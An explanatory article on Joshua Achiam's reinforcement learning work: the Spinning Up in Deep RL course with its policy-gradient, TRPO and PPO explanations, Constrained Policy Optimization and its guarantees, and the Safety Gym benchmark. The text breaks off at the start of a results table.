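# Joshua Achiam's safe reinforcement learning research and Spinning Up in Deep RL

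## Achiam's research years and Spinning Up in Deep RL

Joshua Achiam is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2026. His technical research was in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Much of it concerned safe exploration, in which the program must avoid unacceptable errors while it learns. He also wrote Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free course with working code that OpenAI released on 8 November 2018.

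### Career

In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded talk, Achiam recalled studying physics and aerospace engineering because he hoped for faster-than-light space travel. When he applied to graduate schools around 2013, he decided that artificial intelligence might be a better way to solve such problems. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, where Pieter Abbeel and Shankar Sastry co-chaired his doctoral committee. He started at OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017 and then became a full-time research scientist. He finished his doctorate in spring 2021, so he did a good part of the thesis work while on OpenAI's staff.

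That thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), first covers two ways to explore when rewards are rare or absent, and then covers safety. One method gives the agent a bonus for reaching states that its learned model of the environment predicted poorly. The other, "variational option discovery", trains an agent to produce behaviours distinct enough for a second network to tell apart.

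Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Its job, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI. Five months later he announced that he would leave at the end of July, according to 吕 (2026), *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him in August among the safety and alignment staff who had left.

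Accounts of how long Achiam served differ a little. He wrote "over eight years" in February 2026, and 吕 gave a figure of nearly nine years in July. Counting from the internship, he served about nine years.

### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

Spinning Up begins with the small vocabulary of reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions by a rule called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Given a state $s$, the network outputs a probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ for each action $a$. The return is the total reward over an episode, sometimes discounted so that later rewards count less.

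The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. The advantage of an action is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in the same state. If a simulated robot is in a state with value 10 and stepping left leads to an average return of 12, stepping left has an advantage of 2. An action with an expected return of 7 has an advantage of −3.

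Training means changing $\theta$ so that the expected return $J(\pi_\theta)$ rises, and the policy gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest. *Part 3* of Spinning Up's introduction derives this gradient in stages. The probability of a whole episode is a long product: the chance of the starting state and then, at every step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. A logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient, and this is why the agent can learn without knowing how its environment works. The result is

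$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, R(\tau)\right],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the episode $\tau$.

An estimate of this quantity from a few episodes is correct on average but very noisy, because it weights every action by the reward from the whole episode. Two changes reduce the noise without changing the average. The first is to weight each action only by the reward from that step onward, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The second is to subtract a number from that weight. Any number that depends only on the state leaves the average unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the policy. If the number is the state's value, the weight becomes an estimate of the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$.

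The simplest algorithm built on this formula is vanilla policy gradient (VPG). Spinning Up's page on it, *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, describes the idea as raising the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return and lowering those of actions that lead to lower return.

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action by comparing the rewards that followed it with the prediction of a second neural network, which estimates state values.
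3. Take a step along the gradient, so that actions with positive advantage become likelier and actions with negative advantage less likely.
4. Refit the value network to the returns that the agent actually collected.

The algorithm then discards the data and starts again with the new policy. Researchers call such methods on-policy because they learn only from data collected with the current policy.

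### Keeping each update small

The third step is the weak point because ordinary gradient steps keep the new parameters close to the old ones, but even a small change in parameters can greatly change the policy's behaviour. A single bad step can collapse the policy's performance, according to OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the Spinning Up page on a method that addresses this problem. A bad step does less harm in supervised learning, where the training data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the worsened policy also collects the next batch of data, which may contain little to help it recover. Very small steps are safer but waste experience.

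John Schulman and colleagues had introduced trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, in 2015. It measures the size of a step by behaviour instead of by parameters, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Each update solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,A(s,a)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta_k) \le \delta,$$

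where $r$ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, $A(s,a)$ is the advantage under the old policy, $\theta_k$ are the parameters before the update, the bar denotes an average over states, and $\delta$ is the radius of the trust region. Weighting by the ratio $r$ lets data from the old policy stand in for data from the new one. That substitution is reliable only while the two policies are similar, which is a further reason for the limit. In practice TRPO replaces the objective by a straight-line approximation and the limit by a quadratic one, solves the easier problem, and then shortens the step until the real limit holds and the objective improves. It works, but it needs information about curvature, and that makes the code long and hard to extend.

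Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, aims at the same thing with ordinary gradient steps. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, again a Spinning Up page, covers the variant that the company mainly used, PPO-Clip. With $r$ again for the probability ratio and $\epsilon$ for the clip range, the contribution of one state and action to the objective is

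$$L = \min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The robot's step to the left has an advantage of 2, and Spinning Up's default clip range is 0.2. If an update raises the probability of that step from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. Without clipping, the contribution would be 1.5 × 2 = 3.0. With the ratio clipped at 1.2, it is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the smaller value, 2.4, which would be the same at a ratio of 1.6 or 2. Since raising the ratio further doesn't increase the objective, this sample no longer contributes to the policy update.

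For a bad action with an advantage of −2, lowering its probability no longer increases the objective once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. Clipping does not apply if an update has made the action more likely. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, the contribution is the smaller of −3.0 and −2.4, which is the unclipped value of −3.0, so the gradient still pushes the action's probability back down.

This formula removes the incentive for the policy to move too far, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The incentive is removed separately for each sample, and because all states share one network, a step that suits some samples also changes the probabilities of others. Spinning Up's version takes up to 80 gradient steps on each batch of data, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. The code therefore also uses early stopping, which ends the update once the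 average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold (the default target is 0.01).

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that such fixes, including early stopping, may not have effectively constrained the divergence, and proposes clipping the KL divergence itself. The criticism is fair about the mechanism, since early stopping reacts only after a step has crossed the threshold. Whether that matters depends on how far past the threshold the policy typically lands, and with small steps the overshoot should be modest.

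### What the course contains

Spinning Up grew out of two OpenAI programmes, Scholars and Fellows, in which the company saw people with almost no experience of machine learning become competent quickly when they had the right guidance. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that so many others had asked for the same help that it decided to formalise the advice it had been giving informally. The package has a three-part introduction to the theory, an essay on becoming a researcher, a reading list under thirteen headings, and exercises, including a set on how algorithms fail. Its central component is code, with short, separate implementations of six algorithms.

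VPG, TRPO and PPO are three of the six algorithms. The others, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC), instead learn a function that predicts the return of each action in each state. They can reuse old data, so they need less experience to learn. TD3 corrects DDPG's tendency to overestimate returns, and SAC adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

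Achiam kept the algorithm implementations in Spinning Up largely separate, which was unusual for the time. They share almost nothing except utilities for logging, saving, loading and running in parallel, so a student can read any one of them from top to bottom. They also all have the same structure. Research libraries build their algorithms from shared components, which suits people who already know the field but makes it hard for a newcomer to see which code implements which equation.

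The code also sacrifices some performance for readability. OpenAI's *Introduction* to the course lists tricks that the code leaves out, including the regularisation terms in the original SAC code and, for every algorithm, observation normalisation, which rescales what the agent sees. It describes the results as "reasonably good" and tells readers to be careful about using the implementations in scientific comparisons. The warning matters because people did build research on this code, including OpenAI itself, which reused the PPO implementation in its 2019 Safety Gym benchmark.

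OpenAI's stated reason for creating Spinning Up was safety. It said one of the questions people asked it most often was "If I want to contribute to AI safety, how do I get started?" OpenAI argued that deep learning, and deep reinforcement learning specifically, would be central to powerful AI, and that safety methods must be compatible with whatever form powerful AI takes. People who wanted to work on safety should therefore study deep reinforcement learning, and few people had the skills. OpenAI also argued, more loosely, that helping people understand AI spreads its benefits. The first argument depends on a forecast about which technology would matter, which was uncertain in 2018.

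### The advice to new researchers

Achiam's essay *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (2018) is the most personal part of the course, and he reprinted it as an appendix to his thesis. He mainly advises readers to write the core algorithms from scratch, starting with the simplest. He suggests VPG, then DQN (the deep Q-network, known for learning Atari games), then A2C (advantage actor-critic), PPO and DDPG. A bare VPG fits in about 80 lines, and simple versions of the others take 250 to 300.

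Much of what follows is about bugs. Achiam warns that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", meaning that the program runs without an error message but the agent never learns. The cause is usually a wrong equation or data going to the wrong place. If readers' settings resemble published ones, Achiam tells them to assume there is a bug and look for it before adjusting the settings. He advises testing on more than one toy problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, because a broken program sometimes succeeds on a single task. Runs on these problems take less than five minutes. He also recommends logging as many statistics as possible and occasionally watching videos of the agent.

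Achiam offers three starting points for choosing a project. Improving an existing method is the easiest for a novice and takes a few months, but if the improvement fails, the project is over. Working on a task nobody has solved can take a year or more and may need a breakthrough, though the researcher tends to learn something even from failure. Inventing a new problem usually means building the benchmark too, and such problems "come up when they come up".

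The part on rigour is the strictest.

- Spend as much time tuning the method you compare against as you spend on your own.
- Run everything with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run: at least three, and ten or more to be thorough.
- Once tuning is over, launch fresh runs and commit in advance to reporting whatever comes out.
- Remove or replace each component of a new method in turn, to find out which of them produces the gain.

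Achiam notes that two groups of runs of the same algorithm, with different random seeds, can vary so much that they look like different algorithms. Given that variation, three seeds is a low minimum. It was probably a concession to students' limited computing power.

OpenAI also tried teaching the material in person. More than 500 people applied for a workshop at its San Francisco office on 2 February 2019; about 90 attended and nearly 300 more followed the livestream. Achiam's review of the day, OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2019), describes three hours of talks. Achiam spoke on the foundations, Matthias Plappert on a robot hand that learned in simulation, and Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, on the difficulty of specifying what an agent should do. In the afternoon participants worked on projects, with volunteers available to help. The breakout sessions were the high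 point of the afternoon; in one, a volunteer led the group through writing DQN. One participant praised the individual help. However, many participants did not know what to work on or ran out of time, and Achiam concluded that one day was too short for project work and that OpenAI should prepare more ready-made projects. He had hoped that workshops would deliver mentorship at scale. The mentorship worked, but it reached only about 90 people.

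### Use and present state

People did learn from the course, though slowly. One learner, junshern, reports in *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* about 360 hours of part-time study over six months, with the first three months spent on prerequisites and the last three on implementing key algorithms. Peng's *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2021), a University of Texas presentation on TRPO, takes its introductory material from Spinning Up. The essay also has a Chinese version, *深度强化学习研究者的资料*. A note in *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, part of the widely used reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, acknowledges borrowing code from Spinning Up. These examples are good evidence that people used Spinning Up, but weaker evidence of how well the course teaches, because people who gave up early rarely write about it.

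The software has become outdated. OpenAI reviewed the project in April 2019 and found that users wanted versions in other programming libraries, more free environments and more algorithms, especially DQN. Three people had already written their own versions in PyTorch, which was displacing TensorFlow, the library Spinning Up used. In January 2020, OpenAI added PyTorch implementations and put the project into maintenance mode, promising to fix breaking bugs but planning no major updates. OpenAI never added an implementation of DQN, the second algorithm on the essay's list.

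According to the installation instructions in Achiam's *Spinning Up Documentation* (2020), the package requires Python 3.6 and supports only Linux and Apple computers. The instructions describe the MuJoCo physics simulator, which many of the examples depend on, as proprietary software that needs a licence. MuJoCo has since become free, Python 3.6 has had no security updates since the end of 2021, and Gymnasium has replaced Gym, the library that supplied the environments. Even in November 2020, a learner, jbkjr, reported in *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2020) having several problems getting the package to work. Anyone who wants to run the code today should expect to rebuild an old software environment or port the algorithms.

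The explanations have lasted better, largely because PPO was later used to train language models, a use that the course did not anticipate and a field to which Achiam himself later turned. OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from human feedback, according to Wolfe's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*. The developers of verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, still call PPO one of the most widely used algorithms and refer readers to Spinning Up's page for details. Successors such as group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keep the clipped ratio but drop the value network, scoring each answer against the average of several answers to the same prompt.

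Spinning Up's code has little to do with safety, although OpenAI justified the resource on safety grounds. Safety is one of thirteen headings in the reading list, and none of the six algorithms can limit the harm an agent does while it learns. Their trust regions and clipping protect the policy from collapse but don't protect the agent's surroundings. All six explore by acting partly at random, so an agent discovers that an action is harmful by taking it, and avoids it afterwards only if the harm lowers the reward. In 2017, Achiam had published Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that adds an explicit limit on harm to TRPO's update. The reading list includes that paper under its safety heading, but the course doesn't implement the algorithm.

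## Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps each new policy's predicted harm within a limit that the designer sets in advance. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that a policy nearly meets such a limit at every update. In one of their examples, a factory robot arm learns to assemble a new product by trial and error. Before it has learned the job, it could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

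### Costs and limits

The problem that CPO addresses is a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman described in a 1999 book. It adds to the ordinary reinforcement learning problem a cost function $C$, which assigns a number to each step just as the reward function does, and a limit $d$. The expected cost of a policy is

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

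where $\gamma$, a number just below 1, is the discount factor. The agent's task is then

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A designer can impose several costs, each with its own limit, but all the 2017 experiments use only one.

CPO limits a policy's average cost per episode. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, an episode's discounted total cannot exceed 200. A policy with zero cost in 19 of every 20 episodes and a cost of 200 in the other has an expected cost of 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability of a high-cost episode instead, because an average gives little information about rare disasters.

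In his thesis, Achiam argues that a limit suits safety requirements because there is usually a point beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. He also considers the objection that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. He answers that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions. He conjectures that learned costs would also transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

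### Fixed penalties and the Lagrangian method

The simplest way to discourage harm is to have the agent maximise reward minus $\nu C$, where $C$ measures harm and $\nu$ is a fixed penalty coefficient. Achiam gives two reasons why this fails. A designer can't work out before training which coefficient will give the desired level of safety. And even a coefficient that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe during training.

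The Lagrangian method solves the first problem by learning the coefficient. After each batch of experience it applies the update

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If the limit is 10, the measured cost is 30 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the coefficient rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, and it falls again if the cost goes lower. The 2017 paper calls this primal-dual optimization, or PDO.

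The second problem remains because the coefficient responds only to costs that the agent has already incurred. If the agent discovers a dangerous but high-reward behaviour, it can exploit it for many updates before the penalty grows large enough to discourage it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting. A higher learning rate shortens the delay, but then the penalty tends to overshoot and the agent becomes too cautious.

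### Predicting the cost of a new policy

To stay within the limit at every update, an algorithm has to predict the cost of a new policy $\pi'$ from data that the current policy $\pi$ collected. Sham Kakade and John Langford had published an exact formula for the difference in return in 2002:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The difference in return between the new and old policies is proportional to the average advantage of the new policy's actions, measured with the old policy's value function. This average is taken over the states that the new policy would visit, and the algorithm has no data on those. Like TRPO, CPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead, and Achiam and colleagues derived a bound on the resulting error.

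1. The error depends on how differently the two policies distribute their time over states. It is at most proportional to that difference multiplied by $\epsilon$, the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with PPO's clip range.)
2. The policies visit different states only because they choose different actions. One changed action can alter everything that follows, and with discounting the effect lasts for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The difference in states is therefore at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in action probabilities.
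3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the difference in action probabilities by the square root of half the KL divergence.

Together these steps give

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\ -\ \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The same argument works for costs, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages and the last term added instead of subtracted. The new policy's cost is then at most the old policy's cost, plus the predicted change, plus a margin for error that grows as the two policies differ more.

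Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any single state. The new bound uses the average over states, which is what TRPO limits in practice, so it also gave TRPO a firmer justification. The paper acknowledges that Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time.

### What the guarantee is worth

The bound leads directly to a safe update, which keeps the new policy's predicted cost plus the safety margin within $d$ and subtracts a similar margin from the objective. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the starting policy is within the limit, this update never breaks the limit and never lowers the return. However, when the discount factor is close to 1, the margins are so large that the policy would hardly change.

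CPO therefore drops both margins and restricts the distance directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

This update keeps the predicted cost within the limit, but the true cost can exceed it by as much as the missing margin. With the divergence at its maximum $\delta$, the worst-case excess is

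$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ now refers to cost advantages.

For $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula allows the total discounted cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee excludes no possible total. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995 and limits from 0.1 to 10. At that discount factor, the permitted excess is about 5,600 and the largest possible total is 200. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a $\delta$ of about five billionths.

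The value $\epsilon = 1$ is illustrative. If the new policy behaves almost like the old one in every state, $\epsilon$ is much smaller. But the trust region limits only the average divergence across states, while $\epsilon$ is determined by the worst state. In the $\gamma = 0.99$ example, $\epsilon$ would have to fall below about 0.07 for the bound to exclude any outcome.

The figure of 1,400 is so large partly because of how the theorem was proved. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove that the CPO paper's lower bound on the difference in return, even after rescaling by $1-\gamma$, goes to minus infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the true difference, rescaled in the same way, stays finite. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, replace one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a coefficient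 that depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process, and their bound does not degenerate. Their bound is for rewards, but the same reasoning should apply to costs. The figure of 1,400 is therefore poor evidence that CPO overshoots badly, but the 2017 theorem cannot guarantee that CPO is safe at ordinary settings.

In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues say the method guarantees "near-constraint satisfaction", which is generous given these numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that it "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", but their proof of that covers only the update with the safety margins, a version they did not run.

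### The practical algorithm

Even the update without margins is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO uses the same approximations as TRPO, with straight lines for reward and cost and a quadratic for the KL divergence. If $x$ is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\ g^{T}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{T}x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{T}Hx \le \delta.$$

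Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward objective, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, $c$ is the current cost minus the limit, and the matrix $H$ measures how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. Each iteration runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps (50,000 or 100,000 in the experiments) and estimate $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$.
2. Check whether any step inside the trust region would bring the predicted cost within the limit.
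3. If one exists, solve the dual problem, an equivalent problem with one unknown for the trust region and one for each cost limit. This is far easier than searching over thousands of parameters, and with a single limit there is an explicit formula. The solution has the form $x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$.
4. If none exists, take a recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows and ignores reward.
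5. Shorten the proposed step until estimates from the batch satisfy the cost condition and the KL limit. This is the line search.

The $\nu$ in step 3 is a penalty coefficient, just as in the Lagrangian method. CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so it has no memory and no learning rate. (Anyone who implements the explicit formula from the paper's appendix should note that it leaves out the ½ in the trust region, which makes the steps too short.)

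A two-parameter example shows the effect. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so a step's length is at most 1. The reward gradient is (1, 0), the cost gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and the cost is 0.3 below the limit. Without the cost constraint, the best step is (1, 0), which adds 0.6 to the cost and exceeds the limit by 0.3. CPO's step is about (0.943, −0.332). It adds exactly 0.3 to the cost and keeps 94% of the predicted gain in reward, because it moves the second parameter in a direction that lowers cost and doesn't affect reward.

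The penalty coefficient for that step is about 0.35. A Lagrangian method that started with a coefficient of 0 would take the step (1, 0) and exceed the limit. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would then raise its coefficient to 0.003.

If the cost were instead 1.5 above the limit, no allowed step could remove the whole excess, since a step of length 1 changes the predicted cost by at most 1. The recovery step, (−0.6, −0.8), cuts the excess to 0.5 and lowers the predicted reward by 0.6. An excess below 1 needs no recovery step, because the ordinary update can choose the step with the highest predicted reward among those that remove the excess.

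All these figures are predictions, and in practice their inputs are all estimates. Tangri and Calliess point out that CPO's bounds leave out estimation error. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the costs that CPO's value network predicted with averages over 1,000 actual episodes and found that the predictions were consistently too low. They attribute this to updates meant to lower cost, which favour actions whose cost the network underestimates. If two actions both cost 5 and the network's estimates are 4 and 6, the policy moves towards the one with the estimate of 4. CPO measures its current cost from real episodes, so the bias mainly affects the predicted change in cost, which is supposed to keep the next policy within the limit.

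### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with simulated robots. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running fast around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip down the middle. For the simplest robot, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends only 2.5 to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so the robot can learn about the boundary only from the cost. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

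The robots were a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. The team trained every combination of robot and task except the humanoid on Gather.

| Environment | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 5 |
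| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 10 |

A limit of 0.1 in Point-Gather allows about one bomb in every ten episodes, on a map with eight bombs and only two apples.

Achiam and his coauthors compared CPO with unconstrained TRPO and with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region steps and line search as CPO. The two constrained algorithms therefore differed mainly in how they set the penalty coefficient. TRPO exceeded the limit in every environment, so the limits did rule out the behaviour that earned the most reward.

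CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly on it in the two with the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but strayed from it during training. In Ant-Circle, the clearest case, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked because the penalty could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high penalty coefficient of 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but substantially reduced its reward.

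Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, ants trained with a coefficient of 1 pursued reward and incurred very high constraint costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have to find a usable value in between through repeated training runs, and each failed run could cause the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

The case against the Lagrangian method is weaker than the case against fixed penalties. Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the coefficient, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one, 0.01. They count not having to tune such a rate as an advantage of CPO. But CPO also needed some tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, they had to change a setting that controls how far into the future the cost advantage estimates extend. Without that change, the algorithm overestimated the cost gradient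 and took unsafe steps.

### Cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues expected the approximations to cause some violations, so they added a safety factor. In every environment except Point-Gather, where episodes are very short, CPO limited a larger, "shaped" cost:

$$C^{+} = C + \Delta.$$

The extra term $\Delta$ is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point mass and 20 for the others), as predicted by a small neural network trained alongside the policy. In Ant-Gather, $\Delta$ is that probability multiplied by 0.01. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit keeps the true cost within it too. Shaping also gives the agent a warning before the robot enters an unsafe state, whereas the true cost is zero until then.

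Except for Point-Gather, the published learning curves show the shaped cost, not the true cost. When a curve sits at the limit, the true cost was probably somewhat lower, and a spike in the Lagrangian method's curve mixes actual violations with predicted ones. The paper reports the true cost in a separate test on Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather. In that test, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, and without shaping CPO came close to meeting the limit. Strict compliance therefore depended mostly on shaping, but the good results did not depend entirely on it.

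Achiam and colleagues released their code for rllab, the research library they had used. In his 2021 thesis, Achiam reported the same results but now claimed only that CPO enforced limits better in "these experiments", and he added that the comparison with Lagrangian methods was "complicated". By then he had tested both on Safety Gym, a larger benchmark, and CPO had done worse.

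## Safety Gym and the return to Lagrangian methods

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how safely a reinforcement learning agent behaves while it learns. OpenAI released it on 21 November 2019. Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei described it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which also made a general case for constraints and found that CPO performed worse than the Lagrangian method on the new tasks. Achiam's next algorithm therefore improved the Lagrangian method, which CPO had outperformed in 2017.

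### The case for constraints

Ray and colleagues wanted designers to state safety requirements separately from the task, as limits on cost. They drew on safety engineering, which makes a system safe by keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy, so OpenAI would set an acceptable collision rate instead.

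Ray and colleagues rejected two definitions of safety that other researchers had used. Under the first, an agent is safe if its return never falls, or if its return varies little. This confuses task performance with safety, since a robot can earn a steady return and still hit people. Under the second, an agent is safe if it can always get back to any state it has left. This forbids every irreversible action, including useful ones such as welding two parts together.

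The objection that constraints only move the specification problem came from research on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Achiam and his coauthors had already replied in the 2019 paper that algorithms can learn costs from people and that these costs may transfer between tasks, and Achiam repeated this reply in his thesis. They also argued in the paper that splitting behaviour into "do"s and "don't"s narrows what a learning algorithm has to search, so it should need less data.

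The Safety Gym experiments do not test these claims about easier learning and transfer, because the simulator supplies every cost exactly. The reply also only partly answers the objection, since a cost function learned from people can still miss a hazard that nobody thought to label.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a plane with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions (Goal), pressing a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or pushing a box to a series of positions (Push).

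Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels. The nine environments at level 0 have no constraints and let researchers check that an agent can learn the task at all. The 18 at levels 1 and 2 contain unsafe elements, more densely at level 2:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot must not enter;
- vases, which it must not touch or move;
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles;
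- gremlins, which are moving objects;
- buttons other than the highlighted one.

The robot detects objects around it through a coarse simulated lidar. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In the benchmark, any step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1, whatever the kind, so brushing against a vase counts as much as running into a gremlin.

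### Three measures of an agent

Ray and colleagues measured the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of environment steps taken in training. They set the cost limit at 25 per episode. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent whose average cost per episode over all of training was within the limit has a cost rate of at most 25 / 1,000 = 0.025.

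The cost rate counts every unsafe event during training, including early ones that a test of the finished policy would miss. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the rate hides instability, since an agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 can have the same rate as one that stays at 25. A very long run can also bring the rate down despite many unsafe events at the start.

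"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it. Among agents that keep it, one ranks above another if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

They divided each result by unconstrained PPO's result so that they could average over different environments. The violation score uses only the cost above the limit. For example, if PPO's average cost is 125, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 100, and a score of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 84.

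### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm with three random seeds in all 18 constrained environments. They added the Lagrangian penalty to TRPO and PPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
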